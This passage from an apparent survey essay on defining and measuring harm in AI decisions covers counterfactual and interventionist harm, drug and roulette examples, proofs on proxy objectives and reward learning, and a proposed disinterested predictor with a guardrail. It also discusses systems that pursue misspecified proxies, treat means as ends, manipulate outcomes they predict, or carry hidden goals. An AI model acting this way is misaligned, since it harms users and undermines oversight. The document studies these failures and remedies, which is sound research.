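Suppose a system has learned the outcome statistics of its present environment, maximises the person's own expected utility, and is free to take the default action. It will choose another action only if that action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. So it never does interventionist harm, whatever outcome shift has occurred. It is also as helpful as a plain maximiser, because it acts in the same way.

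For example, if half of all patients become allergic to treatment 2, its counterfactual harm is 0.25. Its interventionist harm is zero, because the survival rate is 50% with or without the treatment.

The guarantee holds only if all of its conditions are met. If a hospital has to give one of two drugs and both save fewer people than no treatment would, even the better drug does interventionist harm. A system that fails to relearn also does interventionist harm. If the allergy spreads to 60% of patients and the system keeps prescribing treatment 2, 40% survive instead of 50%. A system with an objective other than the person's utility, such as the number of drugs it prescribes, may choose a harmful drug even with perfect statistics.

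Interventionist harm also depends on what doctors can observe. Treatment 2 lowers survival among robust patients from 100% to 80%, so giving it to them counts as harmful if doctors can identify them. If doctors can't, robust patients are part of a larger group whose survival rises from 50% to 80%, and the treatment counts as harmless. If everyone gets the treatment, it kills the same 100 robust people per 1,000 patients in both cases.

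### The case for averages and the reply

Averages have the advantage that a trial can measure them, whereas it can't measure counterfactual harm. Koch and colleagues quote Sarvet and Stensrud's complaint that "we have no direct evidence that these principal strata exist". Principal strata are groups such as the patients who would live untreated but die if treated. Dawid and Senn call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided" and defend the standard practice of treating patients if and only if treatment raises average survival.

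*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes the opposing position of Mueller and Pearl, who take "first do no harm" to mean that killing a patient should count for more than saving one. Their rule seems to be that a doctor should treat when the share of patients who benefit exceeds 1 + λ times the share harmed. Harm-penalised utility gives the same rule when the default is no treatment, and setting λ = 0 turns this rule into Dawid and Senn's. A doctor with λ = 4 would therefore refuse to give treatment 2, which Dawid and Senn would prescribe.

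The lack of data is a good reason to distrust any exact figure for harm, but it doesn't show that killing someone is no worse than failing to save them. A designer who sets λ to zero because harm is hard to measure has still taken a side on that moral question.

### Golf clubs and thieves

Philosophers have raised a different kind of objection, using cases where the counterfactual account seems to give the wrong answer. Richens and colleagues discuss several of these cases.

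The omission problem concerns failures to help. Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. Bob would have been better off with them, so on a simple reading of the account Alice has harmed him, although most people would say she has only failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues solve this by measuring harm against a default action. Alice owes Bob nothing, so the default is that she keeps the clubs, and keeping them does no harm. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, and keeping them harms him.

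This gives sensible verdicts, but whoever picks the default makes the moral judgement about what Alice owes Bob. A system that computes harm from a causal model can't derive that judgement from the model.

Pre-emption is harder. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs, and if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob ends up without clubs either way, so the basic formula gives Alice's theft a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues therefore offer a second version of their measure, which counts only the effects that run along chosen causal paths. Alice's theft affects Bob directly, and also indirectly by preventing Eve's theft. To measure the direct harm, they keep Eve's behaviour as it actually was (she stole nothing) and ask what would have happened if Alice had stolen nothing either. Bob would still have his clubs, so by this measure Alice harmed him.

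But someone has to choose the paths, and two further cases show how much depends on the choice:

- Bob has $2. Alice steals $1, which stops Eve from stealing both.
- Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, so she shoots Bob to give him a painless death.

Intuitively, Alice harms Bob in the robbery but not in the shooting. Both cases have the same causal model, in which Bob's utility is 2 if nobody touches him, 1 if Alice acts and 0 if Eve does. If we count all paths, Alice raises Bob's utility from 0 to 1, because Eve would otherwise have acted, so she does no harm in either case. If we count only the direct path, she lowers it from 2 to 1 and harms him in both. A modeller who wants to match intuition has to count different paths in the two cases, for reasons that aren't in the causal model.

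*A Causal Analysis of Harm* objects that this freedom lets modellers tailor their results. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the impossibility theorems, which use the basic formula and count every effect of the action.

### A default utility instead of a default action

Beckers and his co-authors replace both the default action and the choice of paths. They say an action harms someone if the person's utility is below a default level d and the action actually caused this outcome instead of a better one.

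Actual causation is broader than the usual test of whether the outcome would have been different without the action. It allows the modeller to hold some other facts fixed while changing the action. For example, suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him. But if the modeller removes the heart attack while holding fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

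If u is the person's actual utility and u′ the utility of the better outcome, the amount of harm is

max{0, min(d, u′) − u}.

If there are several better outcomes to compare with, the harm is the largest value that any of the comparisons gives. Suppose a restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is $20, and the waiter's utility is the tip in dollars divided by 100. A customer who has only $5 and tips $1 causes a harm of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, because the waiter could not have received more than $5. A customer who has $30 and tips $20 causes no harm, although a larger tip would have been better for the waiter.

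Beckers and colleagues apply the definition to the two drugs, with survival as the default utility. Treatment 2 causes every death that follows it, including those of patients the disease would otherwise have killed, so its harm is 0.2. Treatment 1 kills no one directly, but of the 200 patients per 1,000 who die after it, 160 would have survived on treatment 2, so choosing treatment 1 caused their deaths. The other 40 would have died under every option. By the same reasoning, leaving everyone untreated harms 460 people per 1,000, because at least one drug would have saved them.

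| Definition of harm | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventionist, compared with no treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual, compared with no treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Actual causation, with survival as default utility | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

This definition does not help factual objectives. If the drugs swap mechanisms, treatment 1 has a harm of 0.2 and treatment 2 a harm of 0.16, while the outcome statistics stay the same. A system with a factual objective will therefore rank the drugs as before and be wrong in one of the two worlds. It also cannot avoid harm by treating nobody, because under this definition withholding treatment has the most harm, as well as the lowest survival. In this example the definition therefore closes the loophole in Theorem 4, which is that an objective can always favour the default action.

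#### Objections and replies

Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, so no treatment would be preferable to treatment 2. That conclusion follows if the hospital cares only about minimising harm. Richens and colleagues propose weighing harm against utility. Under their harm-penalised utility, treatment 2 is better than no treatment as long as λ is below 3.

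*A Causal Analysis of Harm* raises a related problem with the example of a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and gives a patient medication that causes a rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor counts as having caused no harm, although the medication clearly harmed the patient. Comparing the medication with no treatment avoids this result, but a system that has to make decisions needs one default in advance, and the example shows that a natural choice of default can leave out real injuries.

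People can also disagree about what the default utility should be. Beckers and colleagues imagine a patient who can take medication, which gives a stable life with a utility of 0.5, or have surgery, which offers a full cure but has a small probability p of causing death. If the default is full health, surgery does less expected harm, so a harm-minimising doctor recommends it. If the patient has got used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p, so the doctor recommends medication.

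In another of the group's examples, Bob is the driver of an autonomous car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but he would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence, which injures him less badly than the collision would have, so it has helped him compared with doing nothing. But Bob says he could have swerved out of danger if the car had alerted him, and it has harmed him compared with that option. Under the definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, where the default is that Bob is uninjured, the car harms him even if its only alternative was to do nothing, though the manufacturer can still argue that the harm was justified.

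Beckers and colleagues also criticise adding up harm across people. A hospital could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and save five patients with his organs. Killing him increases expected utility, and also harm-penalised utility when λ is below 4, because the benefit is five lives and the harm is one. As a partial remedy, they suggest an extra penalty for policies that concentrate harm on a small or identifiable group.

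Richens and colleagues say the rival definition counts harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute except in simple models. They could not use it for their aripiprazole model, where doses and outcomes vary continuously. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that the computing time probably grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case, but they expect most practical cases to have few variables or symmetries that simplify the calculation.

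### Three tuberculosis treatments in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud's main argument against counterfactual harm is that it can lead to inconsistent choices. They show this by comparing all three options in their tuberculosis example. The table ranks the possible outcomes from 1 to 6 and gives the result for each sixth of the patients.

| Option | Outcome for each sixth of patients |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
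| Strong antibiotics | 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6 |

Here 1 is death within a year, 2 is an infection resistant to strong antibiotics, 3 is an infection resistant to weak ones, 4 is latent infection, 5 is a cure with side effects and 6 is a cure without them. The example adapts a puzzle about dice. Each row lists the faces of one of three dice, and each die tends to beat one of the others and lose to the other.

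Suppose doctors switch to a new treatment whenever it benefits at least as many patients as it harms. Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for at least half of the patients, so the doctors switch to them. Weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for at least half, so the doctors switch again. But leaving patients untreated is better than weak antibiotics for at least two thirds, so the doctors return to giving no treatment. These minimums hold for any joint distribution of potential outcomes. If the outcomes are independent, the three proportions are 58%, 58% and 69%.

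If the doctors use the ranks as utilities, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5, so none does interventionist harm. Other utilities break the tie, and whichever ones the doctors adopt, expected utility never ranks the options in a circle. But the ranking depends on which utilities they choose. One of Sawant and Stensrud's utility scales puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and another reverses that order.

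The doctors' rule differs from Richens and colleagues' measure in two ways. As Sawant and Stensrud themselves point out, it counts the people harmed but ignores how much they lose. It gives no more weight to the one sixth of patients who escape death by switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics than to the sixth who may escape side effects by switching to weak ones. The rule also changes the baseline at every step, because the treatment in use becomes the new default.

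Harm-penalised utility with one fixed default gives each option a single score, so its ranking of the options can't be circular. In the next table, the default is no treatment, the outcomes are assumed to be independent, and the six outcomes have utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, as on the first of those scales.

| λ | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.17 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
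| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 | 4.31 |
| 3 | 4.17 | 3.50 | 2.92 |

The best option depends on λ, but each row has a clear order.

Correcting either feature of the rule would break the circle. If doctors still count people but always compare with no treatment, strong antibiotics come first, no treatment second and weak antibiotics last. If they measure losses but let the default change, each switch that harms someone has to raise expected utility, so they can never return to their starting point. However, with the ranks as utilities, any positive λ makes them keep whichever treatment they already use. The example is therefore a good argument against counting harms with a shifting baseline, but it doesn't apply to the objective in Theorem 2.

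### Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, give an example with two options and two outcomes, in which the size of losses and the number of comparisons do not matter. A player of Russian roulette can stay in the present game, with a survival probability of 5/6, or switch to another, with a survival probability of 6/7. The results of the two games are independent.

| | Survives the new game | Dies in the new game |
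|---|---|---|
| Survives the present game | 30/42 | 5/42 |
| Dies in the present game | 6/42 | 1/42 |

Suppose that a death caused by switching counts as −1 and a life saved by switching counts as 0.5. The value of switching is then

0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21,

so the player should stay with the deadlier game. Harm-penalised utility with the present game as the default gives the same advice whenever λ is above 0.2. This seems absurd, because nobody would turn down a better chance of survival on the grounds that the new gun might "kill" someone whom the old one would have spared.

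Gelman and Mikhaeil think the mistake is to treat the result of each spin as a fixed fact about the player. They propose averaging over the randomness in each game before comparing the games. Switching then raises every player's chance of survival from 5/6 to 6/7, so it leaves nobody worse off, and its value is 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84.

Gelman and Mikhaeil would not average in every case. Suppose an antidote to a deadly snakebite fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition, and a new antidote fails in the 1/7 who have a different, independent condition. The numbers are the same as in roulette, but switching now kills particular people whom the old antidote would have saved. In this case Gelman and Mikhaeil keep the asymmetric weights, and the result is again −1/21.

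The distinction also matters for the two drugs. If recovery without treatment depends on a lasting trait, treatment 2 lowers the survival chance of robust patients from 1 to 0.8, a harm of 0.1 even if the fatal reaction is pure luck. If recovery is also pure luck, treatment 2 raises everyone's chance from 0.5 to 0.8 and harms nobody. A trial that gives each patient one treatment can't distinguish these cases, so this remedy also needs knowledge beyond the outcome statistics.

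The physical difference between traits and luck does not settle every case either. Gelman and Mikhaeil imagine a company that must choose between losing every customer whose Social Security number is a multiple of 6 and losing every customer whose number is a multiple of 7. Each customer's fate is fixed in advance, but the groups do not differ in any relevant way, and Gelman and Mikhaeil think averaging could make sense here too.

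Koch and colleagues doubt both the problem and the remedy. Their bail example uses the same probabilities as the roulette example, and in the bail case it seems reasonable to accept a slightly higher rearrest rate to avoid rearrests that the court itself causes. They think the roulette example shows only that these weights are wrong for roulette.

They also show that the remedy is ambiguous. Write p₀ and p₁ for the survival probabilities in the present and the new game. One way to extend the original weights to probabilities is to give switching a value of 0.5 if p₁ is higher and −1 if p₀ is higher, which favours the new game. Another is

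0.5 × (1 − p₀) × p₁ − p₀ × (1 − p₁),

which equals −1/21 and favours the old one. Both formulas agree with the original weights whenever the outcomes are certain, so the weights alone don't determine which to use.

### Rational choice over all potential outcomes

Gelman and Mikhaeil also argue that utilities which depend on unrealised outcomes violate the standard axioms of rational choice, which von Neumann and Morgenstern formulated in the 1940s. There are four:

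- Completeness: the decision maker can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: anyone who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery between A and C to a lottery between B and C with the same odds.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when they amount to maximising the expected value of some utility function. Koch and colleagues apply this theorem to a decision maker who ranks lotteries over complete descriptions rather than over what happens. Each description includes the action taken and the outcome under every available action. A utility that depends on potential outcomes, such as harm-penalised utility with a fixed default, is an ordinary utility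 function on these descriptions, so maximising its expected value satisfies all four axioms.

Violations appear when someone describes these preferences only in terms of realised outcomes. In the tuberculosis example, "strong antibiotics when the alternative is no treatment" and "strong antibiotics when the alternative is weak antibiotics" are different objects in the richer space, so the doctors' three choices don't contradict each other. They seem to form a circle only if one calls both objects just "strong antibiotics".

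This defends the logic of the choices, but doctors who follow the pairwise rule will still cycle through the treatments. Koch and colleagues themselves say that the natural way to pick the best of three treatments is to use one utility function that covers all of them, which guarantees a transitive ranking. Such a ranking can be odd in another way, because the order of two treatments may depend on which other treatments exist, even if nobody can choose those. Harm-penalised utility avoids this because each treatment's score depends only on that treatment and the default.

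Gelman and Mikhaeil's averaging method, by contrast, can break the independence axiom even in the richer space. Suppose, as in Koch and colleagues' version, that switching is worth 0.5 if the new game has the higher survival probability and 0 otherwise. Switching is then worth 0.5 to a player who is certain to die in the old game and live in the new one, and 0 to a player who is certain of the reverse. A player with a 40% chance of being in the first position and a 60% chance of being in the second has a survival probability of 0.6 in the old game and 0.4 in the new one. Switching is again worth 0 to this player, so the 40% chance of being in the better position adds no value.

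People seem to care about outcomes they missed. Koch and colleagues cite experiments by Kahneman and Tversky in which most participants preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance divided by four, so no utility function of money alone fits both choices, but one that includes regret at missing a better result does. The experiments are evidence about how people choose, but not about how a medical system should choose.

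Koch and colleagues identify the extra axiom that separates the two camps. It requires indifference between any two situations in which the decision maker takes the same action in the same context and the realised outcomes have the same probabilities. Together with the other four axioms, it rules out all but factual utilities. Survival under treatment 2 is 80% whether the allergy occurs only in robust people or only in people who would have died anyway. Anyone who accepts the axiom must therefore be indifferent between giving the drug to the first population, where it kills 200 people per 1,000 who would have lived, and giving it to the second, where it kills none.

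## Proofs about wrong objectives and policies that are not retrained

People who disagree about this axiom can still agree that a system does badly if it leaves its user worse off on average. In the following proofs, harm means a loss of the user's utility. The systems fail because they pursue something other than that utility or keep a policy that suited an earlier environment.

### One failing situation

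Suppose a medical system saves 80% of patients, but its policy would kill anyone who takes a certain blood thinner. No such patients appeared in training. If the system is used without retraining at a hospital where 1% of patients take the drug, the survival rate falls to 0.99 × 0.8 = 79.2%.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) proves that a shift like this exists for any policy that fails at some task. The proof moves a share η of the weight in the original mix of tasks onto one task that the policy fails. No event's probability changes by more than η, but the policy now fails with probability at least η. A task here consists of an environment and a way of scoring what happens in it, so the task it fails can also be a familiar one in which the same actions now lead to different outcomes.

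If scores run from 0 to 1, the average falls by η times the gap between the old average and the score on the failing task, so it falls by at most η. A small shift of this kind does little damage unless a failure lowers the score far more than a success raises it. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as −10,000, moving 0.1% of the weight to the failing task lowers the average by about 10.

Majumdar concludes that "arbitrarily small" shifts can make a system lose general intelligence, which the paper defines partly by a tolerated failure rate. But the proof works only if η exceeds that rate. If a system never fails on the original mix and is allowed to fail 5% of the time, it still counts as generally intelligent under any shift smaller than 5%.

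If the shift has no limit, it can put all the probability on the policy's worst task. A policy that is not retrained is therefore safe under every shift only if it is safe in every situation. Random tests can't establish this. If a situation where the policy fails makes up 1% of cases, 100 random tests will miss it 37% of the time, which is one reason some training methods search for the environments with the largest regret.

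### Leaving out something the user cares about

A system with the wrong objective can do far more damage, because it steers towards bad situations instead of reaching them by chance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a user who cares about several attributes of the world and a system whose proxy objective includes only some of them. In their example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but put only the first two into its objective. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity take more effort, and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

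In the model, the user's utility U rises with the level of every attribute. The attributes compete for limited resources, so their levels s must satisfy the constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each level. Every attribute has a lowest possible level. The system changes the world gradually and eventually raises its proxy objective as high as the constraint allows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the proxy score, so the process could not yet have converged.

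A case with two attributes shows what this can cost. Let w be watch time and q the user's well-being, with w + q ≤ 4 and

U = −2^(−w) − 2^(−q).

Each unit that an attribute loses doubles the cost of the shortage. The system maximises watch time alone.

| Watch time | Well-being | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −1.06 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.06 |
| 6 | −2 | −4.02 |
| 10 | −6 | −64.00 |
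| 14 | −10 | −1,024.00 |

At first, pursuing the proxy raises the user's utility, which peaks when the two attributes are equal. Someone who evaluated the system only up to that point would find that more watch time always made users better off. Beyond that point, each further increase in watch time takes away more utility than it adds.

The final loss depends on how far well-being can fall. If its lowest level is −2, utility ends at −4.02. If the environment then changes so that well-being can fall to −10, for example because a new video format has a stronger effect on users, a system that retrains perfectly on the same proxy will lower utility to −1,024. Unlike the harm in Theorem 4, this loss would be visible in ordinary data on well-being, provided someone collected them.

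#### When the loss has no limit

An omitted attribute can fall to its minimum without loss to the user. For example, if utility were w + q, each added unit of watch time would make up for a lost unit of well-being, and the total would stay at 4.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the exact condition for the opposite case, in which the user's utility can fall below any level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every utility level, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough in either direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad. The result holds for every choice of proxy attributes and every optimisation method.

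The condition is met if utility and resource use are both sums with a separate term for each attribute, each further unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. The watch-time example meets all three requirements.

The recommendation system in the paper does not quite fit. Its constraint limits the sum of the squared attributes to 100, and the square of a negative attribute grows as the attribute falls. Pushing diversity below zero would therefore use up resources instead of freeing them, so a system that maximises the sum of its two proxy attributes leaves the other two at zero. This limits the loss, with total utility at about 14 out of a possible 20.

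#### Restricting or supervising the system

One remedy is to forbid the system from changing the attributes that its objective omits. The proxy can then be the user's own utility with those attributes fixed at their present levels, so any change that raises the proxy also raises the user's utility. But this restriction can make the system useless. In the example, holding well-being at 4 leaves no resources for watch time, so the user's utility stays at −1.06 instead of rising to −0.50. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to protect a large and unknown set of attributes.

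Their other remedy is supervision. A person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the system off. In the worst case supervision guarantees nothing, because the system might destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the next check. The safest choice in that case is to switch the system off immediately.

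Supervision works better if the system never wastes resources, so that it lowers an omitted attribute only when this lets it raise one in the proxy. The supervisor can then put into the proxy whichever attributes currently bring the most utility per unit of resources, and small changes will make the user better off. At the start of the example, a little more watch time is worth 16 times as much as the well-being it displaces. This advantage disappears once both are at 2, so the supervisor has to stop the system there. The system must therefore move slowly between checks and must not obstruct changes to its objective.

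Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each check, the supervisor names only the attributes with the highest and lowest return on resources, and the system leaves all others unchanged. If utility has diminishing returns and the resources needed to increase an attribute do not fall as it grows, repeating this leads to the best possible state. The supervisor never has to write a complete objective, but must identify those two extremes at every check.

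### Treating means as ends

An objective can also go wrong by rewarding too many things. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that concludes she enjoys vegetables will cook more of them instead of finding her a healthier ice cream. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a slight mistake of this kind can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

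Their proof uses an environment with three states. The system spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε, and if it succeeds, the system moves to a second state, the means, with a reward of −1. The system can stay there or move on to the third state, the goal, which has a large reward M. After the goal, it returns to the common state.

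Let ε be 0.01 and M be 1,000. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 999, or about 9.8 per step. Now suppose the objective wrongly gives the means a reward of 50. Making round trips then scores 1,050 every 102 steps, or 10.3 per step, but staying at the means scores 50 per step. The system therefore stays there permanently, and the user gets −1 per step, the lowest average possible.

Marklund and colleagues describe the general mistake as a reward proportional to

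(1 − β) · r + β · V,

where r is the true reward of a state and V is its value, meaning the future reward that a person can expect from it, relative to the long-run average. The number β measures how far the objective confuses the two. For any fixed β above zero, however small, the system ends up at −1 if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

A common way of learning rewards from human choices can produce this mistake. The method assumes that people compare only the rewards along two short courses of events, but people also consider where each course leaves them. Marklund and colleagues model such choices and prove that, if people compare single steps from the same starting state, unlimited data will lead the method to learn each state's value instead of its reward. In their environment, the system then stays at the means whenever

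M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²),

which is about 1.01 for ε = 0.01. The goal is worth pursuing only if M is above 1, so the method fails in almost every case that matters.

The proofs cover only this small environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever a system can't visit the most rewarding states often but can linger in unrewarding states that lead to them.

In such an environment, retraining after a change can be worse than keeping the old policy. Suppose the system could not stay at the means during training. With the flawed reward of 50, it would learn to make round trips, as the user wants. If staying later becomes possible, a system that keeps its old policy will still earn 9.8 per step, while one that retrains will settle at −1.

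### What a system has to know to adapt without retraining

A system with the right objective does not need retraining if it can work out a good policy from a description of what has changed. Richens and Everitt prove that if such a system has low regret under every shift in a large class, it must have learned a causal model of its environment, because its policies contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate one. The errors in the reconstructed model shrink to zero as the regret does. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

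The shifts in this class change a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables, for example by setting it to a fixed value. The class also includes random mixtures of such changes, which the proof uses to find the points at which the system switches from one decision to another.

Consider a system that decides whether its user should carry an umbrella. Carrying one gives a utility of 0.6 in any weather. Going without gives 1 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, so the umbrella is the better choice when the probability of rain is above 40%. An observer wants to find out the usual probability of rain, p, from the system's decisions alone. The observer tells the system that someone will make it rain with probability q and will otherwise leave the weather as it is. If the system switches to the umbrella at q = 0.25, then

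0.25 + 0.75p = 0.4,

and p is 0.2.

The observer can use the same method to find causes. Suppose the observer tells the system that someone will force the air pressure down, and will also force dry weather with probability q. If the system now leaves the umbrella at home only when q is above 0.5, the probability of rain under low pressure must be 0.8. Forcing the pressure down changes the probability of rain, so pressure affects rain. A system that did not know this could not have switched at the right value of q.

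A system that is allowed some regret may switch slightly too early or too late. With a regret of up to 0.03, a switch at q = 0.25 shows only that p is between 0.16 and 0.24. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables and found that the reconstructed models became less accurate as the allowed regret grew.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. The system must cope with shifts in all the environment's variables, and the best decision must depend on the environment. It also excludes a few finely balanced environments, such as those where a variable affects only how much utility varies, not its average. The decision must not influence the variables that determine utility. The theorem can therefore cover carrying an umbrella, which doesn't change the weather, but not the two-treatment example, because giving a drug changes whether a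 patient survives. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended to such decisions.

#### Whether such a model is enough to measure counterfactual harm

The reconstructed model is a causal Bayesian network, which gives the probabilities of all variables under every intervention. In general, it doesn't determine the joint distribution of potential outcomes. Richens and Everitt nevertheless include harm among the concepts that a capable system's causal model could support.

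This is correct for the decisions that their theorem covers. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather that day, so the utility function gives the result of both choices on that day. If carrying the umbrella is the default, going without it lowers the user's utility by 0.6 whenever it rains, and the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

Drugs are different because the action changes the outcome. A network with only treatment and survival consists of three survival rates, which are the same in the original and swapped worlds. Even if the theorem extends to such decisions, a system could have zero regret under every shift in these variables without distinguishing the two worlds.

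The system would need to know more if the shifts also covered patients' traits. Suppose everyone becomes robust to the disease. In the original world, treatment 1 then saves all patients and treatment 2 saves 80%, while in the swapped world these results are reversed. A system that always adapts correctly must therefore know which treatment causes the allergy. If the traits in the model leave nothing about survival to chance, the model also determines how much harm each treatment does.

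### Inferring expected harm from behaviour

The observer in the umbrella example can find out what the system would do under any shift, but Bellot and colleagues consider one who has seen the system only in its original setting. They assume that the system maximises expected utility according to some internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in that setting. The system's beliefs are the probabilities in this model.

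They prove that when an outcome can only be good or bad, the observer can calculate a range for the harm the system expects a decision to do. The formula they print for this range is wrong. In the two-treatment example it gives 0.3 to 0.5, which is the range for the share of patients who would live whether or not they took the drug. Under their own definition of harm, the range is 0 to 0.2, the same as Kallus derives for a perfect trial.

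Watching the system therefore reveals no more about its expected harm than a trial reveals about actual harm. A system that prescribes treatment 2 may have an internal model in which the drug kills nobody who would otherwise have lived, or one in which it kills 200 such people per 1,000.

Predicting what the system will do after a shift is even harder. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can't rule out any decision if the system learns that the mechanism behind some variable has changed, but not how. Suppose a drug works for some patients only at high blood pressure and for others only at low blood pressure. The system may infer that patients now have the blood pressure at which the drug works for them, or that they have the opposite, and both inferences are compatible with everything it did before.

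Partial information helps a little. In the medical example, where a second drug fixed every patient's blood pressure, the difference in expected utility was between −0.4 and 0.8. If the observer and the system know only that the share of patients with high blood pressure has risen from 40% to 90%, the range for those patients is −0.55 to 1.

The observer may also be wrong about the objective. Suppose blood pressure is again fixed, but the system pursues its own concept of health, which agrees with the intended measure at least 90% of the time when that measure indicates good health. The range is then −0.64 to 0.82.

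### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A more radical response is to build a system that doesn't maximise utility. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad set of initial assumptions and a fixed body of data.

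Most text enters the data as a record that a particular person made a particular claim. The predictor has to explain why people write what they do, including when they express goals or try to deceive. This is meant to keep it from adopting those goals or repeating the claims as facts.

Training also never uses the consequences of the predictor's answers as a reward. A prediction can change what it predicts. Suppose a forecast that a bank will probably fail would cause customers to withdraw their money, while a reassuring forecast would keep the bank open, so that either forecast would come true. A system rewarded for accuracy after the event might learn to bring about whichever result is easier to predict. In the proposed design, the predictor treats releasing a forecast as an action whose effects it must estimate, and separate code with explicit rules chooses between self-consistent forecasts.

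That code also contains a guardrail. It uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harmful event is if the system releases an answer, compared with withholding it. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold, the system withholds it. Like interventionist harm, the guardrail compares probabilities under two actions, with withholding the answer as the default.

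#### The safety theorem

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers behind the guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harmful event above a safety limit. Their theorem states that at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The definition of R groups all possible predictors into bands with similar training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share in any band. If at most one predictor in a million were dangerous in every band, and training raised that share at most a hundredfold, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000.

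The inequality follows from simple algebra, but the safety case depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are, but do not prove it. They consider only harms that would require many coordinated errors, such as a long series of false assurances that the steps of a dangerous plan are safe. Random networks should very rarely produce such a pattern, so R should be tiny. Training does not reward answers for their consequences, so it does not directly favour the pattern, and C should be modest.

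The argument about C is weaker because a single hidden goal inside the network could produce all the coordinated errors, so they need not arise one by one. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a goal would still have to produce a rare pattern of errors that training does not reward. They also require the system to state the intermediate claims behind its more elaborate predictions, but acknowledge that the network might hold beliefs it can't put into words.

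#### What happens after a shift

Because the theorem measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, it covers only harm that someone could have anticipated from the data and doesn't guarantee safety under every shift. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, the posterior may underestimate it, and a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will then underestimate it too. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude honest mistakes of this kind.

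They also assume that every future event follows the same causal mechanism as some past event. The predictor may be uncertain which mechanism that is, and new data can change its estimate. But the assumption fails if an outcome shift introduces a new mechanism. Given only survival rates, an honest predictor could not distinguish the original drug world from the swapped one either. It could only report uncertainty about which drug kills people who would have recovered.

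#### What the design gives up

The ban on rewards for consequences rules out much of current practice. Developers could not use reinforcement learning to make the predictor better at achieving results, or train it on whether people like its answers. They could not even choose between two versions by checking which one made better predictions after release. They could use such outcomes only as ordinary observations in the data for a later training run. The proposal also rules out starting from an existing language model. It describes what the software that labels the training text must achieve, but doesn't provide an algorithm.

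Users lose some help whenever the guardrail withholds an answer. The predictor can estimate how many patients each drug would save, but a person or another program has to choose the drug. The theorem doesn't cover misuse by people or the safety of an agent built around the predictor. An agent that uses the predictor's estimates to maximise survival is a utility maximiser and has no reason to prefer the drug that harms nobody.

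## Experiments on trained agents in changed environments

The proofs so far show that a wrong objective or a carried-over policy can fail, but not whether ordinary training produces such failures. To find out, researchers train an agent in one set of environments and test it in altered ones. They usually do not retrain the agent after the change, so most of these experiments test carried-over policies.

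### The coin at the end of the level

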